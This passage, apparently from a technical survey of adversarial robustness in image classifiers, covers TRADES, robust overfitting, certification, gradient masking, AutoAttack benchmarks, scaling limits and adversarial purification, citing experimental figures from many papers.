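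Training uses PGD for the search, starting from a tiny random change to the input. Starting at the original input wouldn't work in the multi-class version, because the two outputs are identical there and the gradient is zero.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, with suitable scaling, the two terms give an upper bound on the gap between a classifier's adversarial error and the lowest possible ordinary error. The clean term first goes through a function that depends on the surrogate. They also showed that no better bound of this form can hold for every distribution and classifier, although this one can be loose in particular cases. In their test on handwritten 1s and 3s, the bound was about 1.2%, roughly twice the adversarial error of about 0.6%, though they describe the difference as very small.

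For two labels, the second term can also discourage scores close to zero. In the ball example, with the logistic loss and λ = 1, such scores give a total loss of 1.39, while a constant score of 1.5 gives 1.05. The misleading sequence of classifiers therefore no longer approaches the minimum. For more classes, TRADES compares the two output distributions instead of multiplying scores. If that comparison is a divergence, which is zero whenever the outputs agree, near-zero scores again reach the minimum. Robey and colleagues likewise say that the divergence term leaves TRADES uncalibrated.

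λ controls the balance between clean and robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18's robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and its clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a wider network and 1/λ = 6, TRADES reached 56.6% under 20-step PGD and 84.9% on clean images, compared with 47.0% under PGD and 87.3% on clean images for Mądry and colleagues' network.

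In later experiments, Robey and colleagues found a much smaller difference. When they compared the best checkpoint of each run, TRADES did 1.9 points better than PGD training under 40-step PGD, but 1.0 point worse under APGD, a PGD variant that adapts its step size.

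## Why can robustness on new inputs fall while the training loss falls?

Robust accuracy on new inputs can fall for half of a training run while the adversarial loss on the training examples keeps decreasing. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, training for 200 passes over the data and dividing the learning rate by 10 after passes 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, robust accuracy on test images reached 56.8%. By the end of training it was down to 48.6%, although the adversarial loss on the training images had continued to fall. They found the same pattern on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

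| Data set and budget | Robust accuracy, best / final | Clean accuracy, best / final |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% / 54.4% | 89.8% / 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% / 48.6% | 86.1% / 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% / 21.4% | 52.7% / 54.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% / 14.5% | 63.0% / 49.5% |

Clean accuracy rose slightly on the first three data sets, so anyone tracking only clean accuracy would have missed the problem. The ImageNet figures come from further training of a published network, and its final robust accuracy fluctuated by about 9 points.

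The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that does best on held-out images. With 1,000 held-out images, a ResNet-18 reached 53.1% robust accuracy, close to the 53.3% of the best version in the run. Early stopping also explains most of TRADES's advantage over the network of Mądry and colleagues. The published TRADES score of 56.6% came from a version saved soon after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its score fell to 49.4%. PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same architecture and kind of attack.

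Other standard remedies did worse. Penalties on the weights, and two ways of altering the training images, left the ResNet-18 with robust accuracy between 44.8% and 51.2% at the end of training. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline in robustness more gradual but lowered its peak. Wider networks were more robust, but their robustness still declined. The 2026 paper *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* still calls robust overfitting a central failure mode that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

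A network with robust overfitting withstands the attack on its training images but fails under the same attack on new ones. This differs from catastrophic overfitting, which a stronger attack exposes even on the training images. Rice and colleagues also trained a network with one-step attacks small enough to avoid catastrophic overfitting, and its robust accuracy still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%.

### Robust learning can need more data

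Two years earlier, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had trained a network on CIFAR-10 that fitted the training images even under attack. But its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%, against about 87% on clean ones. The researchers suspected the data set was too small.

They studied this with a simple distribution that has two equally common labels and d features. An input with label y is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each feature. The vector θ has length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1, and σ is of order d^(1/4). A single training example is then enough for a clean error of at most 1%, using the weights w = yx. Under a max-norm budget ε of up to 1/4, averaging yx over order ε²√d examples gives weights with a robust error of at most 1%. With fewer than order ε²√d / ln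 d examples, no learning algorithm can achieve a much lower robust error than always giving the same answer. For a fixed budget, learning a robust classifier with 100 times as many features therefore takes about 10 times as many examples.

Robustness on new inputs can fall because the penalty ε‖w‖₁ from the linear case grows with the noise in the weights. With a million features, entries of θ equal to +1 or −1, σ = 16 and ε = 0.25, one example gives each weight the correct ±1 plus noise of size 16. On a clean input this noise mostly cancels across the features, and the error is about 0.005%. But the adversary gains from the absolute size of every weight, so the noise adds up and the robust error is practically 100%. Averaging 20 examples shrinks the noise in each weight to 3.6 and the robust error to below 0.001%.

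The result depends heavily on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that are always +1 or −1. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust on this data, but rounding each feature back to +1 or −1 removes the perturbation, so one example is enough. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, which may explain why adversarial training leaves only a small gap there.

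More data doesn't always help, either. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (Peng and Yang, 2025) shows that the best achievable adversarial error for estimating a smooth function has two parts. One is the ordinary estimation error, which shrinks with more data. The other depends on the size of the attack and the smoothness of the function, and it dominates once the attack is large enough.

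A shortage of data can explain a gap between training and test robustness, but the training set doesn't shrink between the 100th and 200th passes, so something else must cause the fall in robust accuracy over that period. *Does Order Matter* (2026) accordingly describes the gap and the decline as closely related but distinct phenomena.

### Memorising the perturbed examples

Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, describe a classifier that would produce such a gap. It returns a training example's stored label everywhere inside that example's perturbation set, and behaves like an ordinary, non-robust classifier everywhere else. It is therefore perfectly robust on the training data and accurate on new clean inputs, but slightly perturbed new inputs easily fool it.

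A classifier that is robust only on its training examples can be much smaller than one that is also robust on new inputs. Suppose the classes are more than 2ε apart and a network of moderate size classifies clean inputs well. Memorising the perturbation sets of N training examples with D features then takes only about ND extra parameters, up to logarithmic factors. In the worst case, robustness on new inputs requires a number of parameters exponential in D.

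This doesn't show that gradient descent finds the memorising classifier, so Li and Li also analysed training in a two-layer convolutional network. Each input has one patch that carries the label and other patches of pure noise. The adversary can shrink the informative patch almost to nothing but can't change the noise. The network first learns the informative patch well enough to classify clean inputs. Progress on that patch then stalls, because so little of it survives the attack that learning it better would hardly lower the adversarial loss. The network then fits the noise in each training example. After training, it has almost no robust error on the training data but a robust error of at least about 1/2 on new inputs.

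In a simulation with 20 training examples, robust accuracy was 100% on the training data and 17.5% on new inputs, with 98.5% clean accuracy. The simulation shows memorisation, but the adversary's budget equalled the full strength of the signal, so the adversary could erase the signal completely and no classifier could have had more than 50% robust accuracy on new inputs.

*Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (Fu and Wang, 2023) objects that this theory covers only two-layer networks and doesn't explain how a network loses robustness it already had. In Li and Li's model, the network keeps what it learned about the signal and also memorises noise.

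### Training for too long

Fu and Wang's own explanation concerns very wide networks, whose output is almost linear in the weights. With a squared-error loss, they can solve for the output at any training time t. In ordinary training, the remaining errors on the training examples shrink in proportion to

exp(−Θt),

where Θ is a matrix that describes how much a step on one example changes the output on another. Adversarial training replaces t with a matrix Ξ(t). At infinite width, this amounts to giving each example its own clock, which runs faster the more strongly the adversary attacks that example. After a limited time, the different clocks produce a different classifier from ordinary training. If training continues forever and the perturbations are small, all the errors shrink to zero and both methods end at the same classifier. Early stopping would then work because it preserves the effect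 of the clocks.

As a test, Fu and Wang set the clocks directly to the values that gave the best robustness on held-out images. With 12,000 CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 8/255, an infinitely wide three-layer network with these clocks reached 23.5% robust accuracy, compared with 2.8% at the end point of ordinary training and 26.9% for a finite network trained with PGD. The clocks can therefore account for a good deal of robustness.

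The claim that the effect disappears is less convincing, because it depends on how the theory models the attack. The modelled attack starts at the clean input and follows the slope of the squared error. Once the network fits that input exactly, the slope is zero, so the attack can't move and adversarial training becomes ordinary training. PGD with a random start wouldn't get stuck there. The CIFAR-10 network of Rice and colleagues also still had 48.6% robust accuracy after 200 passes, while ordinary training gives close to zero, so if the network was moving towards the ordinary solution, it was still far from it.

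Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, also connect overfitting with training time. They study convex losses when several computers train together, and derive an upper bound on the gap between training and test performance that grows with the perturbation budget and the number of steps. Their experiments with logistic regression agree, but the bound alone doesn't prove that the gap must grow.

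### Is the loss to blame?

Robey and colleagues, whose BETA training avoided most of the decline in robustness, attribute it to the mismatch between cross-entropy and classification error. But Rice and colleagues found that the adversarial loss on test images rises too, so most of the decline must come from a failure to generalise from training images to new ones.

Memorisation fits this evidence better, because it would lower the loss on the training images while raising it on new ones. It can also act together with the other causes, because scarce data make memorising easier and long training gives the model time to memorise.

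### When adversarial training makes robustness worse

Adversarial training can even produce lower robust accuracy than ordinary training. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) show this in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* for "directed attacks", which remove information about the label, for example by darkening the object in a photograph.

In one of their linear examples, the first of 1,000 features is +6 or −6 depending on the label, and the others are noise with variance 1. There are 50 training examples, and the adversary can shift only the first feature, by up to 4. Even after the shift, the sign of that feature always gives the correct label, so a perfectly robust classifier exists.

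Training approaches the direction with the largest robust margin. With so few examples in so many dimensions, the noise alone can separate the training data with a margin of about 4.5. In ordinary training the signal is 6, so the classifier weights signal to noise in the ratio 6 to 4.5. Adversarial training with a budget of 4 reduces the signal to 2, so the ratio falls to 2 to 4.5 and the classifier relies mostly on memorised noise. Clarysse and colleagues proved that the robust error on new inputs rises steadily with the training budget whenever there are fewer examples than noise features. For typical noise, their formula gives a robust error of 0.4% after ordinary training and 19% after adversarial training with this budget.

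Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect in photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto random backgrounds. The adversary could brighten or darken the bird by up to 0.3 on a 0–1 pixel scale. With 20 training images, the robust error was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training, even with early stopping, which narrowed the difference. They report that adversarial training increased robust error with fewer than about 200 images and reduced it with more. Against motion blur, it already helped with 50 images.

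The result doesn't carry over to the usual max-norm and Euclidean balls, where adversarial training improved robust accuracy even with very few bird images. The result therefore can't explain the decline on CIFAR-10, where early stopping recovers the lost robustness, but it gives an exact case in which attacking the training data makes a model rely more on noise.

### Why generated images help

If memorisation is the problem, more varied training data should reduce it. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, and the best robust accuracy of their ResNet-18 rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. This was the only remedy they tried that clearly improved on early stopping alone. They still needed early stopping, because robust accuracy swung widely late in training.

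More recent work generates the extra images with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into new ones. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) calls this approach arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. Its CIFAR-10 experiments use 1 million, 20 million or 50 million generated images.

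Generated images may help because they make memorisation less useful and harder. In 200 passes over the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, a network sees each original image 200 times, for a total of 10 million examples. A run of the same length on 20 million generated images need not repeat any, and memorising an image that won't appear again doesn't lower later losses. By Li and Li's count, storing the perturbation sets of 50 million images would also take about 1,000 times as many extra parameters as storing those of the original 50,000.

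The diffusion model learns from the same real images as the classifier. In the Gaussian example of Schmidt and colleagues, a generator trained on the same data couldn't overcome the shortage, because their lower bound covers every learning algorithm, including one that first trains a generator. The gains on CIFAR-10 suggest that the real images there contain information about robust classification that ordinary adversarial training doesn't extract. If so, part of the gap that seemed to come from a shortage of data comes from the training method.

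An experiment by Huang and colleagues supports this reading. They added a term to the training loss that encourages the classifier's internal features on a perturbed image to resemble those of the diffusion model. Together with generated images, this term improved clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their analysis suggests that generated images lead the classifier to simpler features that carry over to new inputs, while the extra term helps it use a wider range of robust features.

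But generated data can't replace the inner maximisation. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) reports that training the language model Llama 3 8B on generated data alone limited one attack's success rate to 23% but left the model vulnerable to others. Adding adversarial perturbations during training protected it against both that attack and the others.

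## What does a robust-accuracy score measure?

Most of the robust accuracies quoted so far give the share of inputs on which a particular attack failed. A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable on an input by finding a changed version, within the budget, that the model gets wrong. If the attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so the score is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which the model is right at every point in the perturbation set.

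A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to a particular input alters the prediction, so the fraction of test inputs that are correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy. A linear classifier gets an input right under every allowed change exactly when the worst-case margin y w·x − ε‖w‖₁ is positive. For a network, a simple verifier starts from the range of values each pixel can take and computes bounds on each unit, layer by layer. It certifies the input if the lower bound on the correct label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score.

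A verifier that bounds each unit separately can fail to certify a safe input, because the separate ranges ignore how units vary together. Suppose the correct label leads by 0.5 + u − v, where u and v are units that always have the same value, between 0 and 1. The lead is always 0.5, but the separate ranges of u and v allow anything from −0.5 to 1.5, so the verifier can't certify the input.

Suppose an attack breaks 30 of 100 inputs, counting any that the model already gets wrong, and a verifier certifies that the model is right throughout the perturbation sets of 50 others. True robust accuracy on these 100 inputs is between 50% and 70%, because the remaining 20 are neither broken nor certified. A stronger attack might break some of those 20, which would lower the upper bound, and a better verifier might certify some, which would raise the lower bound.

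Running several attacks tightens the upper bound, because an input counts as robust only if all of them fail. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a face classifier kept 88.8% accuracy under one attack, 16.9% under a second and 0.9% under each of two more, but it classified none of the 1,024 test images correctly under all four.

The bound also depends on the attack staying within the budget. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes an attack by Jie Zhang and colleagues that had apparently cut a defence's robust accuracy to almost zero. Each round of the attack limited its own change to 8/255 but started from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255 over 20 rounds. The attackers acknowledged the mistake. With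 the budget enforced, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. But Fort, who co-designed the defence, tested a stronger version than the one Zhang and colleagues attacked, so this figure doesn't show how well their target would have done.

### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

An attack can also fail because the model has no useful gradient. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters its rounded value, so the gradient with respect to the input is zero and PGD stays at its starting point. A larger change within the budget could still push many pixels to the next level and cause a misclassification.

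*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how common this was. Of nine defences from one conference, seven relied on uninformative gradients. Some used steps like rounding, which have no useful gradient, some added randomness, and some made the gradients vanish or explode. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. For steps like rounding, the attacks used the gradient of a smooth approximation, and for random defences, they averaged the gradient over many draws.

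Extreme confidence can have the same effect in an otherwise ordinary model. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged, so true robust accuracy stays the same. But with two labels and an original margin of 1, the slope of the logistic loss falls from 0.27 to a value so small that a computer rounds it to zero.

Raina and colleagues measured this on their film-review classifier, which had 89.0% clean accuracy. They made it overconfident by dividing its scores by a small number, called the temperature, and then attacked it in two ways. The first attack used the overconfident probabilities directly. The second fitted a new temperature on held-out reviews to make the probabilities realistic, searched for adversarial texts using the rescaled model, and tried those texts on the overconfident one.

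| Attack | Original model | Overconfident model | Overconfident model, attacked after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (changes words) | 17.8% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| PWWS (changes words) | 20.4% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| DeepWordBug (changes characters) | 20.1% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| BAE (changes words) | 31.4% | 37.7% | 31.4% |

These attacks follow changes in the predicted probability, so extreme underconfidence can also make them less effective. When the model gave its chosen label a probability of only 50.00007%, its accuracy under DeepWordBug was 32.2%. Fitting the temperature to held-out reviews lowered accuracy only to 31.5%, but searching for the temperature at which the attack worked best lowered it to 22.0%.

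Temperature can also produce a real gain if the developer raises it during training, which pushes the scores of different labels further apart. With a training temperature of 200, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, and the gain persisted under the rescaled attack.

The FOSC measure from the convergence theorems can be used to detect gradient searches that stopped early. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that a test based on FOSC flagged 11 of 12 set-ups known to have uninformative gradients. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

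### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 as a standard test that needs no tuning for each defence. As *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes, it combines four attacks:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adapts its step size and raises the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD-T aims at particular wrong labels. Its loss is a ratio of score differences, so multiplying all the scores by 1,000 has no effect on it.
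- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients.

AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, can give a much lower score than PGD alone. A CIFAR-10 network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* had 51.3% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

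RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It accepts only models on which AutoAttack is likely to be reliable. Models must have useful gradients, always give the same output for the same input and not run an optimisation when they make a prediction. These requirements exclude many purifiers. The organisers also invite stronger attacks designed for particular models, so a listed score can fall later.

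Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, recorded the leaderboard in July 2026. Its top entries on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet used MeanSparse, which modifies an already trained network by removing small deviations of its internal features from their averages. The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so it may miss later progress. Two strong results come from papers on vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report one for CIFAR-10 from 2025. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, report one for ImageNet. These appear to be the best scores as of late 2026:

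| Data set and max-norm budget | Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% | Leaderboard, July 2026 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | 95.8% | 74.97% | Wu and colleagues, 2025 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.8% | 62.12% | Leaderboard, July 2026 |

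All four scores are upper bounds. The two CIFAR-10 models differ by 31 of 10,000 test images, too few to say which is more robust. The larger gap on ImageNet is partly due to training data. The ViT-g/14 was trained on more than a billion captioned web images, while 29 of the 30 ImageNet models on the leaderboard used no extra data.

Models ranked by AutoAttack score may rank differently against weaker attackers. AutoAttack has full access to the model, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs and often prepares attacks on a substitute model. *RobustBlack* (2024) found that the ImageNet model with the best AutoAttack score did worse than other leading models against black-box attacks. That model combines a robust network with an ordinary one, and the attackers' substitutes often resemble the ordinary one.

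### Changes outside the perturbation set

A max-norm score is, by itself, little evidence of robustness to other kinds of change. A standard-size ImageNet picture has 150,528 pixel values, and a max-norm budget of 4/255 lets the adversary change all of them, each by at most 4/255 of the full brightness range. This excludes the large changes to a few values that other budgets allow. Another common budget limits the sum of the sizes of all the changes (the ℓ1 norm) to 75, so the adversary can turn 75 values from fully dark to fully bright. A Euclidean budget of 2 allows this for four values.

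Robustness to attacks in one norm carries over to other norms to some extent. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a ViT-g/14 only against max-norm attacks, but it had 70.4% robust accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 2 and 46.7% at an ℓ1 budget of 75. The best earlier model in their comparison for these two norms scored 56.2% and 33.8%.

Architecture can affect how well robustness transfers to other attacks more than it affects robustness to the training attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) changed the training scheme and replaced the layer that cuts an image into patches with a small stack of convolutions. In the figures that Wang, Li and colleagues list, a network with these changes scores 0.5 points higher than a comparable one under the max norm and 4.7 points higher under the Euclidean norm.

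The transfer is still far from complete. *Auto-ART* scored ten CIFAR-10 models by the worst of several norms and measured an average gap of 23.5 percentage points.

Adversarial training also does not directly train a network on images far from the training data. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested robust ImageNet networks on such images. For each pair among four networks, they searched an image generator's inputs for pictures that the two networks labelled differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of 1,008 pictures. Each network agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target it. The majority vote of the other viewers matched a person's choice about 86% of the time.

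The networks' average is 50% by design, because the two networks in a pair always disagree and exactly one of them matches each person's choice. No network stood out, which is informative because a network with the same boundaries as people could have matched their choices about 86% of the time.

Seventeen other robust networks provide a fairer comparison because they weren't used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that networks with higher robust accuracy agreed with people more. The agreement rates don't apply to ordinary photographs, because the pictures came from a search for disagreements between robust networks.

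### Is 100% possible?

The perturbation set can also be too large. If an allowed change makes a picture of a horse look like a deer, the standard score still counts "deer" as an error. Fort showed a lecture audience two attacked images, with changes of at most 8/255, and a short list of labels. Most people labelled a house as a road and the sea as a mountain, as the attacked model did.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied how much this matters on CIFAR-10. They first asked how far larger networks and more data could raise robustness. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted the test loss under attack with the formula

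L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and data set grow, but E remains. B and E also depend on how closely the generated images match the statistics of real ones. Even for a perfect match, the fits put E at about 0.5, which the researchers translate into a maximum robust accuracy of about 90%.

The fits also show how to divide a fixed amount of computation between N and D. With high-quality images, the two should grow at about the same rate, and the previous best network was too large for its training data. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% under AutoAttack, while the earlier network, with 267 million parameters and the same computation, reached 70.7%. Their best network, trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.7%. They estimate that reaching about 90% would take 10³⁰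 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs.

AutoAttack fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions and got about 64% right on average. If people also labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit for networks.

Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. They counted an image as valid if at least two of four judges (the three people and the language model GPT-4) gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's score to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. If attacks made the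 same 727 images invalid for every classifier, a classifier that always agreed with people would score at most about 93% on the standard test.

Both estimates of the limit are uncertain, so their match near 90% is only suggestive. The limit for networks is an extrapolation far beyond the 73.7% they reached. The human figure comes from three people, who also misread some of the images before any attack. The attack was designed to fool the network, so the figure doesn't show how people would do against changes designed to fool them. The evidence that some images become invalid is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the extrapolation. The researchers' preliminary results suggest that attacks during training also create invalid images. If so, adversarial training sometimes teaches a network the wrong label.

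Later CIFAR-10 scores have risen slowly, as the formula predicts. The top leaderboard score in July 2026 was 1.6 points above Bartoldson and colleagues' score. Wu and colleagues raised their larger transformer from 72.2% to 75.0% by training it five times as long. These scores are all about 15 points below the predicted limit, so they don't test whether that limit exists.

On ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues found that robust accuracy kept rising with larger models and more data. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 52.5% for a transformer trained on ImageNet alone and 68.2% for a larger one also trained on more than a billion web images. To keep the compute manageable, they trained mostly on shrunken images with one or two attack steps, then briefly on larger images with three. They estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute.

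Larger networks helped more when there was more training data. With ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the second-largest transformer's robust accuracy was only 0.2 points higher than that of the next one down, but with 13 million images the gap grew to 2.2 points. The perturbation budget for ImageNet is half that for CIFAR-10, and Bartoldson and colleagues did not establish how often attacks make images invalid on other data sets.

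## What changes when a trainable purifier is placed before the classifier?

Adversarial training makes the classifier itself withstand attacks. Another approach puts a purifier in front of it, a module g that tries to remove the adversary's change before the classifier f sees the input. The complete system then predicts f(g(x + δ)). If both modules are trainable, the min-max objective becomes

min over f and g of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ( loss(f(g(x + δ)), y) + λ‖g(x + δ) − x‖ ) ].

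The first term is the classification loss of the complete system. The second, weighted by λ, is the reconstruction error, which is the distance between the purified input and the clean original.

The purifier g and the classifier f form one larger network, f∘g, with the purifier as its first few layers. With λ = 0, the objective is ordinary adversarial training of that network, so the convergence theorems for training a classifier alone apply under the same conditions. The reconstruction error is never negative, so the whole objective, divided by ln 2, is still an upper bound on the adversarial error of f∘g. No deterministic purifier can bring the adversarial error below that of the adversarial Bayes classifier, because f∘g is itself a function of the input.

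All this assumes that the adversary attacks f∘g. An attack on f alone also returns a point in the perturbation set, but the system's loss there can be far below the maximum. In the earlier linear example, with weights (1, 1) and input (1, 0.2), a purifier that replaces (x₁, x₂) with (x₁ − x₂, 0) cancels any equal shift in both features. With ε = 0.25, an attack on f lowers both features by 0.25, so the system's margin stays at 0.8 and its loss at 0.371. An attack on f∘g lowers the first feature and raises the second, which cuts the margin to 0.3 and raises the loss to 0.554. With ε = 0.45, the attack on f still leaves a margin of 0.8, while the attack on f∘g causes a misclassification.

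The difference can be just as large on real images. The purifier in *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) moves each image towards more typical data. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, one version had 87.9% robust accuracy against a 20-step attack on the classifier alone, and 48.2% when the attack targeted the complete system.

The reconstruction term can't replace the classification term. A purifier that returns every input unchanged has a reconstruction error of at most 8/255 per pixel, but it removes none of the perturbation. To defend the classifier, a purifier must remove the small differences that change the classifier's output, and a pixel-by-pixel distance doesn't identify them.

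### AToP

Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, therefore fine-tuned a purifier with the classifier's loss. Their method has five steps.

1. Take a classifier from ordinary training and freeze its parameters.
2. Take a purifier that has already learned to restore damaged images.
3. Damage each input at random, to break up the adversary's pattern.
4. Let the purifier restore the image and the classifier label it.
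5. Attack the training images, then update only the purifier, using its original training loss plus 0.1 times the classifier's cross-entropy.

They tried two purifiers. One was an autoencoder, which compresses an image and rebuilds it. The other came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones.

They also compared three kinds of damage. The mildest erases a quarter of the image in small square patches. A stronger one adds Gaussian noise before erasing the patches. The strongest repeats this four times with patches that together cover the whole image, and keeps only the pixels that the purifier filled in.

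In the GAN version, Lin and colleagues' reconstruction term, as written, compares the purifier's output with the attacked image rather than the clean one. On its own, this term would reward the purifier for reproducing the perturbation, so the classification term has to counteract it. Lin and colleagues accept that some of the perturbation may survive as long as the classifier still gives the right label.

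Their formula maximises the cross-entropy of the complete system, but in the experiments they generated the training examples with one-step FGSM. They don't state whether the FGSM gradient passed through the purifier or only through the classifier. If it passed only through the classifier, training used the weaker attack described above.

Their tests with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 suggest that the choice of training attack mattered. Each cell gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning:

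| Random damage | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased patches | 93.4% / 93.4% | 16.6% / 92.0% | 0.0% / 39.5% |
| Noise and erased patches | 84.2% / 90.0% | 55.1% / 89.8% | 68.0% / 84.4% |
| Every pixel refilled | 76.0% / 80.0% | 68.0% / 70.9% | 70.3% / 73.4% |

With erased patches alone, the fine-tuned system was almost as accurate under FGSM as on clean images, but it failed on most images under PGD. This resembles catastrophic overfitting, although some robustness to PGD remained. Adding noise closed most of the gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy. Refilling every pixel lost so much of the image that low clean accuracy limited robust accuracy.

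The PGD figures are doubtful. Before fine-tuning, the system with noise and erased patches did better against 1,000 steps than against one. A multi-step search with good gradients should find at least as many errors as a single step, so PGD's gradients were probably poor. These attacks computed the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged.

In the main experiments, Lin and colleagues used AutoAttack, averaging its gradients over the random damage. With a WideResNet-28-10 classifier on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised robust accuracy from 59.6% to 72.9% for the GAN purifier and from 44.7% to 59.2% for the autoencoder. They tested 512 images, so the margin of error is about 4 points, well below both gains.

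The system also defended against attacks it hadn't trained on. With a ResNet-50 classifier, it had 73.4% robust accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 1 and 56.4% against an attack that moves pixels slightly. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained against max-norm attacks scored 19.2% and 4.8% on the same tests. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the random damage, which breaks up a perturbation whatever its type.

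AToP does not change the classifier, but training has to run through the purifier, which is slow if the purifier is large. Generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning on them took 62 seconds with the GAN and 144 minutes with a diffusion model. The same group's follow-up, *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024), avoids this slow training by leaving the diffusion model unchanged. It trains a separate robust classifier with a TRADES-like loss and uses that classifier's gradients to guide each denoising step.

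### Which module should learn?

Joint training optimises both the purifier and the classifier, so its minimum objective can't be higher than that of purifier-only training. Lin and colleagues cite one earlier method that adversarially trains only the classifier behind a purifier and another that fine-tunes both. They object that joint training is slow and that retraining the classifier risks overfitting to particular attacks. They didn't run a joint version for comparison. Their closest experiment combined their purifier with an adversarially trained classifier, which raised robust accuracy further but lowered clean accuracy.

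Freezing a non-robust classifier need not make the whole system much less robust. In the two-feature example at ε = 0.25, a purifier that sets the second feature to zero makes the frozen weights (1, 1) behave like (1, 0), which have a lower adversarial loss. A powerful enough purifier could even do the classifying itself, by predicting the label and generating an unmistakable example of that class. The reconstruction term discourages this, but Lin and colleagues observed that their fine-tuned purifier adds information to images that helps the classifier.

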